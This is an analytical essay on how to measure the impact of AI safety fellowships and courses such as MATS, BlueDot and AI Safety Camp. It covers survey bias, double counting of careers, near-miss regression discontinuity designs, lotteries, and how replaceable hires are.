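People whose careers have gone well are more likely to answer an alumni survey, since they have something to report and may still be in touch with the organisers. In AI Safety Camp's survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal. If none of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the rate is about a tenth of that, or 4 out of 249 (1.6%).

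Looking up careers online, as BlueDot and Arb did, largely fixes this problem for the placement rate. It helps much less with the attribution share, because a LinkedIn profile can show where someone works but not where they would have worked otherwise.

Gratitude is another source of bias. A fellow who received a stipend, housing and months of a senior researcher's attention will probably give a generous answer when the programme asks how much it helped. Alumni may also hope for a reference or further funding. An anonymous survey run by someone else would reduce this pressure, but sincere gratitude could still bias the answers.

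Even graduates who aren't trying to please anyone have to guess whether they would have come anyway, because they can't know what they would have done if the course had turned them down. Some will overrate a memorable summer with other fellows, while others will underrate it because they like to think of themselves as self-directed. The eight people who felt that AI Safety Camp had only nudged them may include one or two who would have given up without it. Self-reports probably give too much credit overall, but some individual answers may not.

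### When several programmes claim the same career

Self-reports become even harder to use when a funder adds them up. One researcher, commenting on the Arb assessment, described leaving a job to do AI Safety Camp, taking BlueDot's course at the same time, then attending MATS and getting a grant for independent research. Each of the three programmes could count this person as a success. If each reported a cost of $30,000 per researcher, a funder adding up the reports would count three researchers for $90,000 when there was only one.

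More than one programme can also claim credit for the same organisation. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two founders and four employees of Apollo Research among their alumni's achievements, while a respondent to the MATS survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Both programmes may have been essential. Coefficient Giving's surveys, in which people named up to four influences on their careers, suggest that such overlap is common.

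Two programmes' claims about the same graduate can both be true and still add up to the wrong total. Suppose the graduate needed both programmes. The field would have lost a researcher if either had been missing, so each can truthfully claim a whole career, and the total is two. But if either programme alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither can claim any credit and the total is zero, even though together they produced a researcher.

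Economists have a standard way to divide the credit, called the Shapley value. Each programme's share is the amount it adds when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. In both of the cases above, each programme gets half a career, and the shares add up to one.

In his comments on the Holton and Yagudin assessment, Kidd mentioned the Shapley value but thought it was often hard to apply. He recommended judging each programme by how well it performs its own role. He thought the role of MATS and AI Safety Camp was to help people who already understand the problem become able to do research and get hired. Funders would then put more money into whichever stage was limiting how many people got through.

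Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, rejected the idea of a pipeline with stages, arguing that real careers are messier. Some people attend the camp more than once, and one person who had led a project came back the next year as a participant in someone else's. She proposed that Arb ask people who had done several programmes how much each had mattered. This is reasonable, but it brings back the problems of self-reports.

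Kidd's approach avoids double counting within a stage but doesn't give a funder the total effect of the money spent across all stages. Measuring that would require following individuals across programmes and counting each career once. The count would have to include headhunters' placements, since an engineer who took a course and then got a job through a headhunter could appear in both the course's and the headhunter's records.

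### People who were already on their way

Programmes tend to attract people who are already interested in AI safety, and selective programmes choose the most promising of them. A high placement rate may therefore mostly reflect who got in. The BlueDot study is the clearest example, since four out of five of its newcomers had said in advance that they wanted to work in the field. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run that course, wrote in 2024 that you can never really know which steps people took because of it.

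The problem is likely worse for programmes that come later in a career. Kidd wrote in 2024 that MATS strongly recommended applicants take BlueDot's course first, and that most of its applicants were alumni of that course or had come through personal recommendations. By the time they reach MATS, many of these people have already made the decision that an introductory course is meant to influence.

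In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, at a time when MATS was paying $4,800 a month. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. If so, MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the programme's effect.

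The stipend answer shows that many fellows were very keen. It is weaker evidence that they didn't need MATS, since someone might work for free because they couldn't get a good mentor any other way. A software engineer with savings might give up three months' pay for MATS but go back to his old job if it turned him down. You'd have to ask him what he would have done if MATS had rejected him to tell him apart from someone who would have kept trying until he got in somewhere.

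Kidd replied that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would go elsewhere if they had a better option. MATS pays less than a full-time job at a safety organisation and carries less prestige, so anyone who could get such a job right away would presumably take it. This is a good argument that MATS was the best option most fellows had at the time. But their next best option might have been a year of independent research followed by the same job. Kidd accepts this possibility, since he says MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster, not to be the only reason they enter it.

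### What programmes publish about themselves

Thomas-Walters' comment on the stipend was part of a wider audit in 2026, which covered 17 programmes including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR, Astra and AI Safety Camp. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for and extract the published claims, then checked every figure against the original web page. The results were:

| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
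|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes. Yet every programme that discusses what would have happened otherwise relies on participants' own accounts. The BlueDot and AI Safety Camp studies also used application forms or publication records, but they had no comparison group either, so someone still had to guess what each person would have done.

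Many programmes publish headline figures with very little explanation. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, gives a figure of 70% (58 out of 83) in a donation appeal. BlueDot says 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define "impactful" or give the number of graduates. BlueDot's study of its 2022 course was much more informative.

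Thomas-Walters thought the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which had never had a grant from a major funder, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd suggested the camp did so because its fundraising mostly failed, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. He also pointed out that MATS, the best-funded programme in the audit, tries to publish a lot of data, and said it was working on an updated impact analysis.

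Kidd's most important reply was that better evidence exists but isn't public. He said Coefficient Giving has conducted several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them. He expected it had done the same for its other large grantees, and that the findings contributed to its confidence in them.

This should make us slightly more confident that MATS works. Coefficient Giving has seen data that outsiders haven't, and would presumably fund something else if the results were poor. But nobody else can check how it estimated what fellows would have done otherwise. One commenter objected that a grantmaker's job is to choose the best available grants, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. Another wished that Coefficient Giving would at least publish its rough calculations for grants above $10 million.

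Kidd at first doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily be better than the funder's own. He later agreed that an analysis by a capable team would obviously be better, but thought such a team would be hard to hire. The team would need to understand AI safety strategy as well as statistics, because the field's ultimate goal is to lower the risk of catastrophe, which no one can observe directly. Researchers disagree even about whether some well-known safety techniques have helped. These problems make it hard to judge the value of graduates' work, but they matter much less for judging whether graduates would have entered the field anyway.

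The audit has already led one organisation to publish more. ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps for people moving into AI safety, wasn't among the 17, but it responded by releasing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a survey response rate, an attempt to estimate results for people who didn't respond, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, though not before the bootcamps. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

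## Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place

ML4Good hopes to follow up with rejected applicants, which could show what would have happened to its participants without the bootcamp. Most rejected applicants were weaker or less committed than participants from the start, so near-miss applicants, who fell just short of selection, make a much better comparison. If a fellowship takes 60 people, the person ranked 61st is probably very similar to the person ranked 60th, except that only one of them did the fellowship.

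In the 2026 audit, Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity study, which would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. This is a standard method for evaluating grants and training schemes. Most programmes already have the scores they gave to past applicants, so a study could begin with people who applied years ago.

### How the study would work

Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. The study has four steps:

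1. Collect the scores from past rounds, including those of people the fellowship rejected.
2. Find the cutoff, which here is 70.
3. Look up where everyone near the cutoff was working 18 months after the decision, using LinkedIn, staff pages and publications.
4. Plot the share working full-time on AI safety against the score, and measure the jump at 70.

Applicants with higher scores are more likely to end up in the field with or without the fellowship, so the share who do should rise gradually with score. Suppose it rises from 50% at a score of 60 to almost 60% just below the cutoff, then from 80% at the cutoff to 90% at a score of 80. Comparing everyone above the cutoff with everyone below it gives about 85% against 55%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The gradual rise accounts for 10 of those points. The estimate of the fellowship's effect is the 20-point jump at the cutoff.

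For fellows who only just got in, this gives an attribution share of 25% (20 out of 80) without anyone having to guess what they would have done otherwise.

In practice, some people turn down their offers and others get in from a waiting list. Researchers account for this by using a fuzzy design, in which they divide the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in participation. If 90% of those just above the cutoff took part and 10% of those just below it did, participation jumped by 80 percentage points. A 16-point jump in employment would then imply that taking part raised employment by 20 points.

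### How much selection scores predict

Two applicants one point apart would be similar even if the scores were perfect. But a study needs dozens of people on each side, so it has to include some further from the cutoff. It helps if the scores are noisy, because small differences in score then mean very little.

Thomas-Walters supported this assumption with figures from *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a 2023 post by LawrenceC, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. An anonymous senior researcher had listed 60 junior people they met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most of the ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat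 above average" and "below average".

If we treat these changes as random, someone who starts 0.2 points ahead of another person has about a 54% chance of still being ahead later, and someone who starts two points ahead has about an 85% chance. Ratings like these can separate strong candidates from weak ones, but near a cutoff they are little better than chance. This evidence is weak, because the ratings were impressions from single meetings, not application scores, and the researcher reconstructed the early ones from memory and didn't take the exercise too seriously.

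MATS (2026) has better data from its own selection process. It compared what it knew about fellows when they applied with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS describes fine ranking within the top fifth as "largely guesswork".

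In a random pair of one applicant who had passed selection and one who hadn't, the one who passed had the better coding test score 70% to 78% of the time. But among people who got in, test scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings.

This probably understates how useful the test is. Only admitted fellows have mentor ratings, and someone who got in with a poor coding score must have been impressive in other ways. Mentors' ratings are also imprecise, since a mentor who liked a fellow tended to rate them highly on everything. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application data did somewhat better at predicting who would go on to publish, though MATS tested the predictions on the same small groups used to build them. MATS's selection is noisy enough for a near-miss comparison, but it isn't random.

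A bigger difficulty is that MATS has no single cutoff. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. MATS used a language model to score them, and roughly the top 600 went on to the last stage. Mentors then ranked the people who had applied to work with them, and about 120 received offers.

The cutoff for the last stage wouldn't be a good basis for a study, because passing it gave people only a modest chance of a place. If one in ten of those just above it became fellows, a true effect of 20 points would show up as a jump of only 2. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* also reports that MATS made exceptions to the cutoff for 14 people with good coding scores. Mentors ranked 5 of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the usual way. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* reports that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth at the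 last stage, 2% of the fourth tenth and 38% of the highest, so the share didn't rise steadily with score.

A study of MATS would do better to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first ones they turned down. The roughly 63 people MATS put on its waiting list in that round are natural candidates for the second group. This design would be weaker, because mentors choose partly on impressions that aren't recorded in any score, and those impressions may be right.

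### How many people it would take

Suppose a study compares 60 people just above a cutoff with 60 just below it, and the true shares working in AI safety are 80% and 60%. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the result, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 60) ≈ 0.08, or about 8 percentage points.

By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 times the study's standard error. For this study that is about 23 points, so it would miss the true gap of 20 points nearly a third of the time. If the fellowship's real effect were 10 points, the study would detect it only about one time in five, even though a fellowship with that effect could be well worth its cost.

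| People in each group | Standard error | Smallest gap reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 points | 32 points |
| 60 | 8 points | 23 points |
| 120 | 6 points | 16 points |
| 300 | 4 points | 10 points |

These figures are for a simple comparison of two groups. A full regression discontinuity study needs more people, because it must also estimate how the outcome rises with the score. A fellowship with 60 places also has fewer than 60 fellows near the cutoff, because its best fellows score well above it.

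Thomas-Walters therefore proposed pooling applicants from several programmes. Five programmes with 60 people on each side would reduce the smallest detectable gap to about 10 points. Each programme's scores would have to be measured from its own cutoff, since a 70 at one isn't the same as a 70 at another. A funder could use the resulting average across programmes to judge whether fellowships like these tend to work, but not to decide which of them to fund. A large programme could instead pool its own past rounds, as long as its selection hadn't changed too much between them.

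### What similar studies found elsewhere

The closest parallel to a research fellowship is probably an early-career grant. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch scheme that gave recent PhDs up to €250,000 and funded strictly by score. They compared the applicants ranked just above the cutoff with those ranked just below it:

| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
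|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the original grant. Bol and colleagues found that the grant helped the winners' careers but didn't measurably increase their publications or citations.

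Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely than winners to apply for the later grant. Of all the narrow losers, 40% applied and 10% won, so a quarter of those who applied succeeded. If they had applied as often as the winners and kept that success rate, about 15% would have won, closing roughly a third of the gap.

A fellowship study could easily find the same pattern. If fellows got more jobs than near-misses but did no better research, the fellowship may mainly have given them a credential that employers liked. Rejection could also widen the gap by discouraging near-misses from staying in the field. LawrenceC reports speaking to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another programme turned them down. The comparison would then overstate how much the fellowship helped its participants.

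The Dutch result may also be unusually large. A later replication across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America found that narrowly winning an early grant raised the chance of a later one by only about 3 percentage points. The comparison was less clean because most of those programmes had no strict cutoff, but it covered many more funders.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* found that applicants who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health received $0.29 million less from the agency over the first five years than those who narrowly won one. The difference then disappeared, and the near-misses went on to outperform the narrow winners. A replication suggests that this was because the weaker near-misses were less likely to reapply, leaving an unusually strong group to compare with the winners, and not because failure made them stronger. A fellowship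 study would have the same problem if it looked only at near-misses who were still in AI safety, so it also has to count those who went back to their old jobs.

Like fellowships, start-up accelerators give a cohort of people money, space and advice for a few months. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied 3,258 applicants to Start-Up Chile using a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. Every participant got about $40,000 and a desk in a shared office. About a fifth of each cohort also won places in a "school", which offered monthly meetings to set goals, introductions to important people, and publicity.

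The money and office space had no detectable effect on their own. With the school added, the average number of employees rose from 0.9 to 1.8, and average capital raised rose from about $37,000 to $112,000. This suggests that a fellowship's mentoring and contacts might matter more than its stipend. But only 59 start-ups in the data went through the school, and its effect may have come from the prestige of being chosen. Leatherbee also sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board at the time.

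Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee collected outcomes for all the applicants from the web and used surveys as a check. A fellowship could do much the same with LinkedIn.

The closest example from a community near AI safety is Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), a study of the effective altruism conference EAGxAustralia 2023 by two members of its organising committee. They surveyed attendees before the event and six months after it, and put the same questions to people on the movement's mailing list who hadn't attended. They didn't use the conference's admissions decisions to choose this comparison group, so the study wasn't a regression discontinuity study. Before the conference, attendees already had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for the comparison group, and had applied for far more jobs and grants.

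Across 20 measures of attitudes and behaviour, the only significant difference was in donations. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this was spurious, mainly because some people give once a year and the two surveys covered different months. They concluded that the conference hadn't had a large effect on most attendees. That seems fair, but the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. One commenter calculated that, with only 78 people, it had a 23% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points on its scales. About 200 people in each group would have raised that chance to 80%.

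### Marginal fellows and exceptional ones

A near-miss study measures a programme's effect on people who only just got in. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good objected that these aren't the people a programme is for. In their experience, the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and people who barely got in have never turned out to be among the best. Nobody comparable to the top three gets rejected, so the study can't measure the programme's effect on them.

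Thomas-Walters replied that the top applicants are also the most likely to have entered AI safety anyway. They may do the most good, but the programme may be responsible for less of it. Thomas-Walters accepted that the study would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

The reply holds for who enters the field, but a fellowship might also make an exceptional person better at the work. As an invented example, suppose the top three participants will each produce 10 units of useful research if they enter the field, and the other 12 will each produce 2. If the programme raises the others' chance of entering by 20 percentage points, it adds 4.8 units. If it raises the top three's chance by only 5 points, it adds another 1.5. But if it also makes their research 10% better, that adds about 3 more,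 bringing the top three's total to about 4.5 units, almost as much as everyone else's. A study that only counted jobs would miss those 3 units.

It is also unclear how well programmes can spot exceptional people in advance. The senior researcher quoted by LawrenceC had not at first thought highly of either of the two people who turned out best. If that is common, some exceptional people will be near the cutoff, and a large enough study would include them. The ML4Good commenter's experience suggests the opposite, but it is based on memory and on people who got in. A programme can't tell whether it turned away anyone exceptional unless it follows up the applicants it rejected.

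### Near-misses who join another programme

A good applicant who narrowly misses a place at MATS has plenty of other chances because so many fellowships are running. They might do Astra or SPAR instead, or apply to MATS again four months later. MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they are more likely to get through the early stages of selection.

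The measured gap between participants and near-misses shrinks when some near-misses do another fellowship. Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points compared with no fellowship, and 40% of near-misses do an equally good one elsewhere. The measured gap would then be 12 points.

A funder considering adding ten places to one programme should probably use the figure of 12, because it allows for what rejected applicants would do instead. But if every fellowship closed, applicants would lose those alternatives too, and the loss per fellow would be closer to 20. Even 12 may be too high for an extra place, since a near-miss who goes elsewhere may take another applicant's place there. A study should therefore record which other programmes people joined, and when.

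### Drawing lots

A randomised trial would avoid most of the arguments about cutoffs. A programme could shortlist twice as many good applicants as it had places and choose among them by lottery. One commenter on the audit suggested that MATS do this for a single round. Another proposed giving those who lost the draw a certificate saying that they had reached the final group, so that their rejection wouldn't be mistaken for a sign of a poor application.

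Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that there isn't time. He expects AI that matches human abilities within a few years, and thinks that choosing even slightly worse fellows now could be harmful, particularly if they took up the best mentors' time. He also said that MATS can't impose a lottery on mentors, who are unpaid volunteers, choose their own fellows and are harder to find than good applicants. MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the programme ends.

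The point about mentors is the most persuasive of these. If a mentor strongly prefers one applicant, MATS might lose the mentor by holding a lottery. But a trial could be limited to cases where the mentor has no clear favourite, and there should be quite a few of these if ranking the top applicants is largely guesswork. The problem would then be sample size. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested randomly choosing half of about 60 borderline applicants to attend a conference. With 30 people in each group, a trial of a fellowship could reliably detect a difference in employment only if it were at least 32 percentage points.

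Thomas-Walters answered that Kidd's worry about time is an argument for studying past applicants. No mentor would have to take an unwanted fellow and no cohort would get worse. Applicants from 2024 have already had their 18 months, so the results could come quickly.

A retrospective study is easier to manipulate, however, because a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if it liked the result. Commenters suggested that programmes publish their method and definitions of success before anyone looks at the data, and that whoever classifies people's careers shouldn't know who got in. Privacy is also a concern, because applicants gave their information to get a place, not to take part in research. For past applicants, Thomas-Walters recommended either asking for consent or formally documenting a legal basis for using their data. For future applicants, Thomas-Walters recommended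 adding a consent box to the application form.

No AI safety fellowship appears to have published or announced a regression discontinuity study or a randomised trial by early December 2026. ML4Good has come closest to committing to one, as it intends to follow up rejected applicants. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons, in which participants and job applicants can agree to share their information, which could make pooling data much easier. MATS has already matched several years of participants' applications to their publications and mentors' ratings, but it would still need to look up the careers of the applicants it rejected.

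## Would the job have gone to someone equally good?

A near-miss study can show whether a fellowship brought people into AI safety, but not how much their employers gained by hiring them. That gain depends on how good each employer's second choice was.

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done a job equally well. The runner-up gap measures this as the difference in value to an employer between its first and second choice. Suppose an organisation that tests AI models would get 100 units of useful work a year from its first choice and 80 from its second. The runner-up gap is 20 units. If nobody else could do the job, the post would otherwise stay empty and the hire would be worth the full 100.

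But the gap only measures the effect on one employer. The field also gains or loses from what the runner-up does next and, if the recruit already worked in AI safety, from what happens to the job she left.

### Following the chain of vacancies

When the recruit accepts the job, the runner-up has to look elsewhere and the recruit's old employer has a post to fill. Filling it may open another vacancy somewhere else, and so on. Sociologists call this a vacancy chain. The gain to the field is:

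runner-up gap + what the runner-up adds elsewhere − what the recruit's old employer loses

The last term matters here only if her old employer does safety work. If she was doing something else valuable, that is a loss too, but not to AI safety. The table uses invented numbers, in units of useful work a year, and the runner-up gap is 20 throughout.

| Where the recruit comes from, and what happens next | Runner-up adds elsewhere | Old employer loses | Gain to the field |
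|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the field; the runner-up leaves AI safety | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Outside the field; the runner-up takes a safety job that would have stayed empty | 70 | 0 | 90 |
| Outside the field; the runner-up narrowly beats someone to another safety job, and that person leaves | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Another safety organisation, which finds a slightly weaker replacement from outside; the runner-up leaves | 0 | 15 | 5 |
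| Another safety organisation, which hires the runner-up to replace her | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Another safety organisation, which can't replace her; the runner-up leaves | 0 | 90 | −70 |

A headhunter who counted placements would record one success in every row. The hiring manager would also be equally pleased in every row, because he hired the same person and turned down the same runner-up each time.

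The last row is an extreme case, because few posts stay empty forever. But even if the old employer finds someone just as good after six months, it loses 45 units of work, and the 20-unit annual gap at the new employer takes more than two years to make up for that. Moving people between safety organisations is therefore most useful when the new job suits them much better or the old job is easy to fill.

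The runner-up's next step matters just as much. *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo for a 2025 meeting of effective altruism leaders, recommends that organisations pass on the names of people who got far in a hiring round, often to the final stage, but weren't offered the job. One employer has already vetted these people, which saves the next some effort. In the table, a successful referral could turn a gain of 20 into 30 or even 90. A headhunter could do the same by adding the runner-up from one search to the list for the next. A referral helps less if the runner-up was already applying everywhere suitable.

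### Newcomers displace people too

The same question applies to fieldbuilding. Suppose the software engineer who left an insurance company would never have entered AI safety without her course and fellowship, so she counts fully towards the attribution share. She then gets a job ahead of a runner-up who was almost as good and who goes back to ordinary software work. The field has gained one person and lost another, so the benefit is again just the runner-up gap.

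The number of safety jobs isn't fixed. Employers with money to spare can create a job for a good candidate, and some graduates found their own organisations. Fieldbuilding displaces fewer people when this happens often, and more when hundreds of graduates apply for the same few openings. If the number of jobs were fixed, every newcomer who got one would eventually push someone else out of the field, so training could improve the quality of the people in the field but not increase their number.

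Training also changes the runner-up gap. If fellowships turn out many similar junior researchers, the second choice for a junior research job will be nearly as good as the first. Training another researcher with the same skills then adds little, and so does headhunting one. Fellowships and headhunters would both do more good by looking for people with skills that few applicants have.

### What employers say a better hire is worth

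The best-known attempt to put a price on the runner-up gap comes from the effective altruism movement. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of organisations that build and support the movement. It described a typical hiring round for a junior or senior post and asked how much money would make up for certain losses. The average answers were:

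| Loss the money would make up for | Who gets the money | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | The organisation | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | The organisation | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The community going without a person whose potential lifetime impact matched a typical hire's | The community, for example through a large funder | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

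Going by these averages, the runner-up gap is about a third of the value of filling the post, so the second choice would supply the other two thirds. Rethink Priorities also compared each person's two answers. The median ratio of the value of filling the post to the runner-up gap was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, which suggests that the typical respondent thought the second choice would supply 75% to 80% of the value. A headhunter who finds someone better than an acceptable runner-up therefore does perhaps a fifth to a third as much for the employer as one who fills a post that would have stayed empty.

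The leaders usually valued senior hires at four to five times as many dollars as junior ones, so a mistake in senior hiring costs more. But the runner-up gap is a similar share of the total for both, which gives little reason to think that senior people are harder to replace in proportion to their value.

Some employers may have no acceptable second choice. The median value of hiring a junior second choice rather than nobody was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be about the cost of making a hire. It suggested that organisations might often do better to leave the post empty than to hire their second choice. In those cases the first choice displaces nobody, so the right figure is the value of filling an empty post.

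### Why the averages are so high

For each question, the highest answer was typically a hundred to a thousand times the lowest. A few very large answers can pull the mean far above what most people said. If five leaders answer $20,000, $50,000, $80,000, $100,000 and $2 million, the median is $80,000 and the mean is $450,000. Even in a group of 25, a single answer of $20 million would add $800,000 to the mean.

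Rethink Priorities reported means because it thought they better reflect the total value of many hires, including the occasional extremely valuable one. This makes sense for a funder who supports hundreds of recruits, if the very high answers are right. Someone estimating the value of one ordinary placement should expect a lower figure.

The third row of the table seems to strongly favor fieldbuilding. The average value of a new junior person to the community is 23 times the runner-up gap for a junior post, and the equivalent ratio for senior people is 16. Rethink Priorities observed that a project that added one typical junior hire to the movement each year would seem to warrant a budget of $2 million.

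But the runner-up gap covers one job at one employer, while the community figure covers a whole career. A good placement can also give someone experience that they later use elsewhere, and the runner-up gap leaves most of that out. The community figure is also for someone as good as the people these organisations already hire, and most people who take an introductory course won't reach that standard. And respondents weren't told to subtract the value of the people this newcomer would displace by getting jobs over 30 years.

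Even for the organisations surveyed, the numbers are rough. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered funding, strategy and outreach. Several said their answers might change if they had longer to think, and some found the hiring questions too hard to understand. Many also lead organisations that exist to bring people into the movement, which may make them optimistic about what a new person is worth.

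These figures come from attendees chosen with a particular focus on the movement's branding and funding, not from AI safety employers. On average, the attendees wanted only about 27% of the movement's resources to go to AI. The runner-up gap could be much bigger than these averages at a safety organisation that needs someone to run large testing systems, and much smaller at one with hundreds of good applicants for a junior research post. Rethink Priorities sent a shorter survey to other organisations connected with the movement and saw no sign that they gave lower values, but only five answered the hiring questions. The forum met again in 2025, but no later edition of the survey appears to be public.

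### Earlier surveys gave even higher values

Older figures for the value of a hire still circulate but measure something else. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), managers said how much money would make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work for them or anyone else for three years.

| | 2017 mean | 2017 median | 2018 mean | 2018 median |
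|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hire | $1,300,000 | $250,000 | $1,050,000 | $450,000 |
| Senior hire | $8,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $7,400,000 | $3,000,000 |

These values and the lower ones from 2024 come from different questions, so the fall doesn't mean that hires have become less valuable. In the older question, someone the organisation had already trained could do no work anywhere for three years, and there was no mention of a runner-up.

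The 2018 survey included one question about AI safety jobs. Respondents said how much Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. The mean was $3.3 million and the median $2.5 million. This question is closer to the subject, but only 18 people answered it, most didn't work at such places, and the field has changed enormously since then.

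In a later post about these results, 80,000 Hours considered why the values were so high and advised against using the exact numbers. The most obvious explanation it gave was that the managers were wrong. Most had apparently answered after a couple of minutes' thought, and losing a colleague is much easier to picture than everything you might do with the money or with the hours you'd no longer spend managing that person.

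Another explanation was that money may be worth little to an organisation that can raise it easily. A leader who turns down $1 million to keep an employee may value the employee highly, or may have no good use for another $1 million. This problem affects the 2024 answers too, and it could be worse in AI safety now that funding has grown so much. A high value could then reflect the employer's wealth rather than how much good the hire does, which is what a funder wants to know.

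80,000 Hours also pointed out that keeping an employee saves the cost of finding a replacement. Answers to the 2024 question about first and second choices largely exclude this cost, because the employer has already run the hiring round and can take either person.

Its remaining explanation was that the differences between candidates may really be that large, partly because every hire takes up a manager's time. Suppose, for illustration, that managing someone costs $100,000 a year, and that one candidate would produce $150,000 of value and another $110,000. The first produces only 36% more, but after subtracting the cost of managing them, the employer gains five times as much from the first ($50,000) as from the second ($10,000). If senior researchers' time is as scarce as many people in the field believe, a modest difference in ability could produce a large runner-up gap, especially when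 the better candidate also needs less supervision.

### What one more applicant adds

Besides surveying employers about hypothetical hires, we can use a model to work out how the gap between the hire and the runner-up should change as more people apply. In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, Dan MacKinlay (2025) considers a year with a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. In the model, employers know exactly how much impact each applicant would have and hire the best, but applicants don't know their own potential impact. An extra applicant therefore adds impact only if they get a job, and the amount they add is the difference between their impact and what the person they displace would have had.

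The result depends on how talent varies. In one of MacKinlay's cases, applicants follow an exponential distribution, in which most people are fairly ordinary and higher levels of ability are steadily rarer. Suppose there are 10 jobs and the average applicant would do 100 units of good a year. The gain from the last applicant to join a pool of N people is:

10 × 100 / N

The 100th applicant therefore adds 10 units and the 1,000th adds 1. This drop comes entirely from the falling chance of getting a job. Applicants who get one are still on average 100 units better than the people they displace, however crowded the field becomes.

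In MacKinlay's other case, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few people are many times better than the rest. Being hired over thousands of other applicants then suggests that you may be one of those few, so the more applicants there are, the larger your advantage, on average, over the person you displace.

MacKinlay doesn't model a ceiling on ability, but a ceiling may best describe some junior jobs, where many applicants can do everything the job requires. The table adds this case, with applicants spread evenly between 0 and 200 units. The heavy-tailed values are approximate and use a Fréchet distribution with a shape parameter of 2.

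| Applicants for 10 jobs | Chance of a job | Advantage over the displaced person: ceiling on ability | Exponential | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 11 | 100 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.1 | 100 | 560 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 | 1,800 |

The gain from one more applicant is the advantage multiplied by the chance of a job. With 1,000 applicants, that is about 0.01 units with a ceiling, 1 unit in the exponential case and 5.6 units with a heavy tail. The gain shrinks in all three cases as the pool grows, but at very different speeds. Another hundred graduates would be worth almost nothing to these employers under a ceiling, but might include the best hire of the year with a heavy tail.

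MacKinlay says nobody has measured which case applies to AI safety. The ML4Good commenter's impression that a few participants outdo all the rest would suggest a heavy tail. But a heavy tail only makes the runner-up gap large if employers can recognise exceptional people. MATS fellows' test scores were only weakly related to their mentors' later ratings, which suggests that this is hard. The more an employer's choice among good applicants resembles a lottery, the closer the true runner-up gap is to zero, even if the employer believes it chose someone exceptional.

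### The cost of trying and failing

More applicants also mean more people who try to change careers and fail. MacKinlay's example is Alice, a senior software engineer who donates $18,000 a year and is considering a six-month unpaid break to look for an AI safety job. She will have used up $25,000 if she fails, and will lose about $78,000 a year in pay and donations combined if she succeeds.

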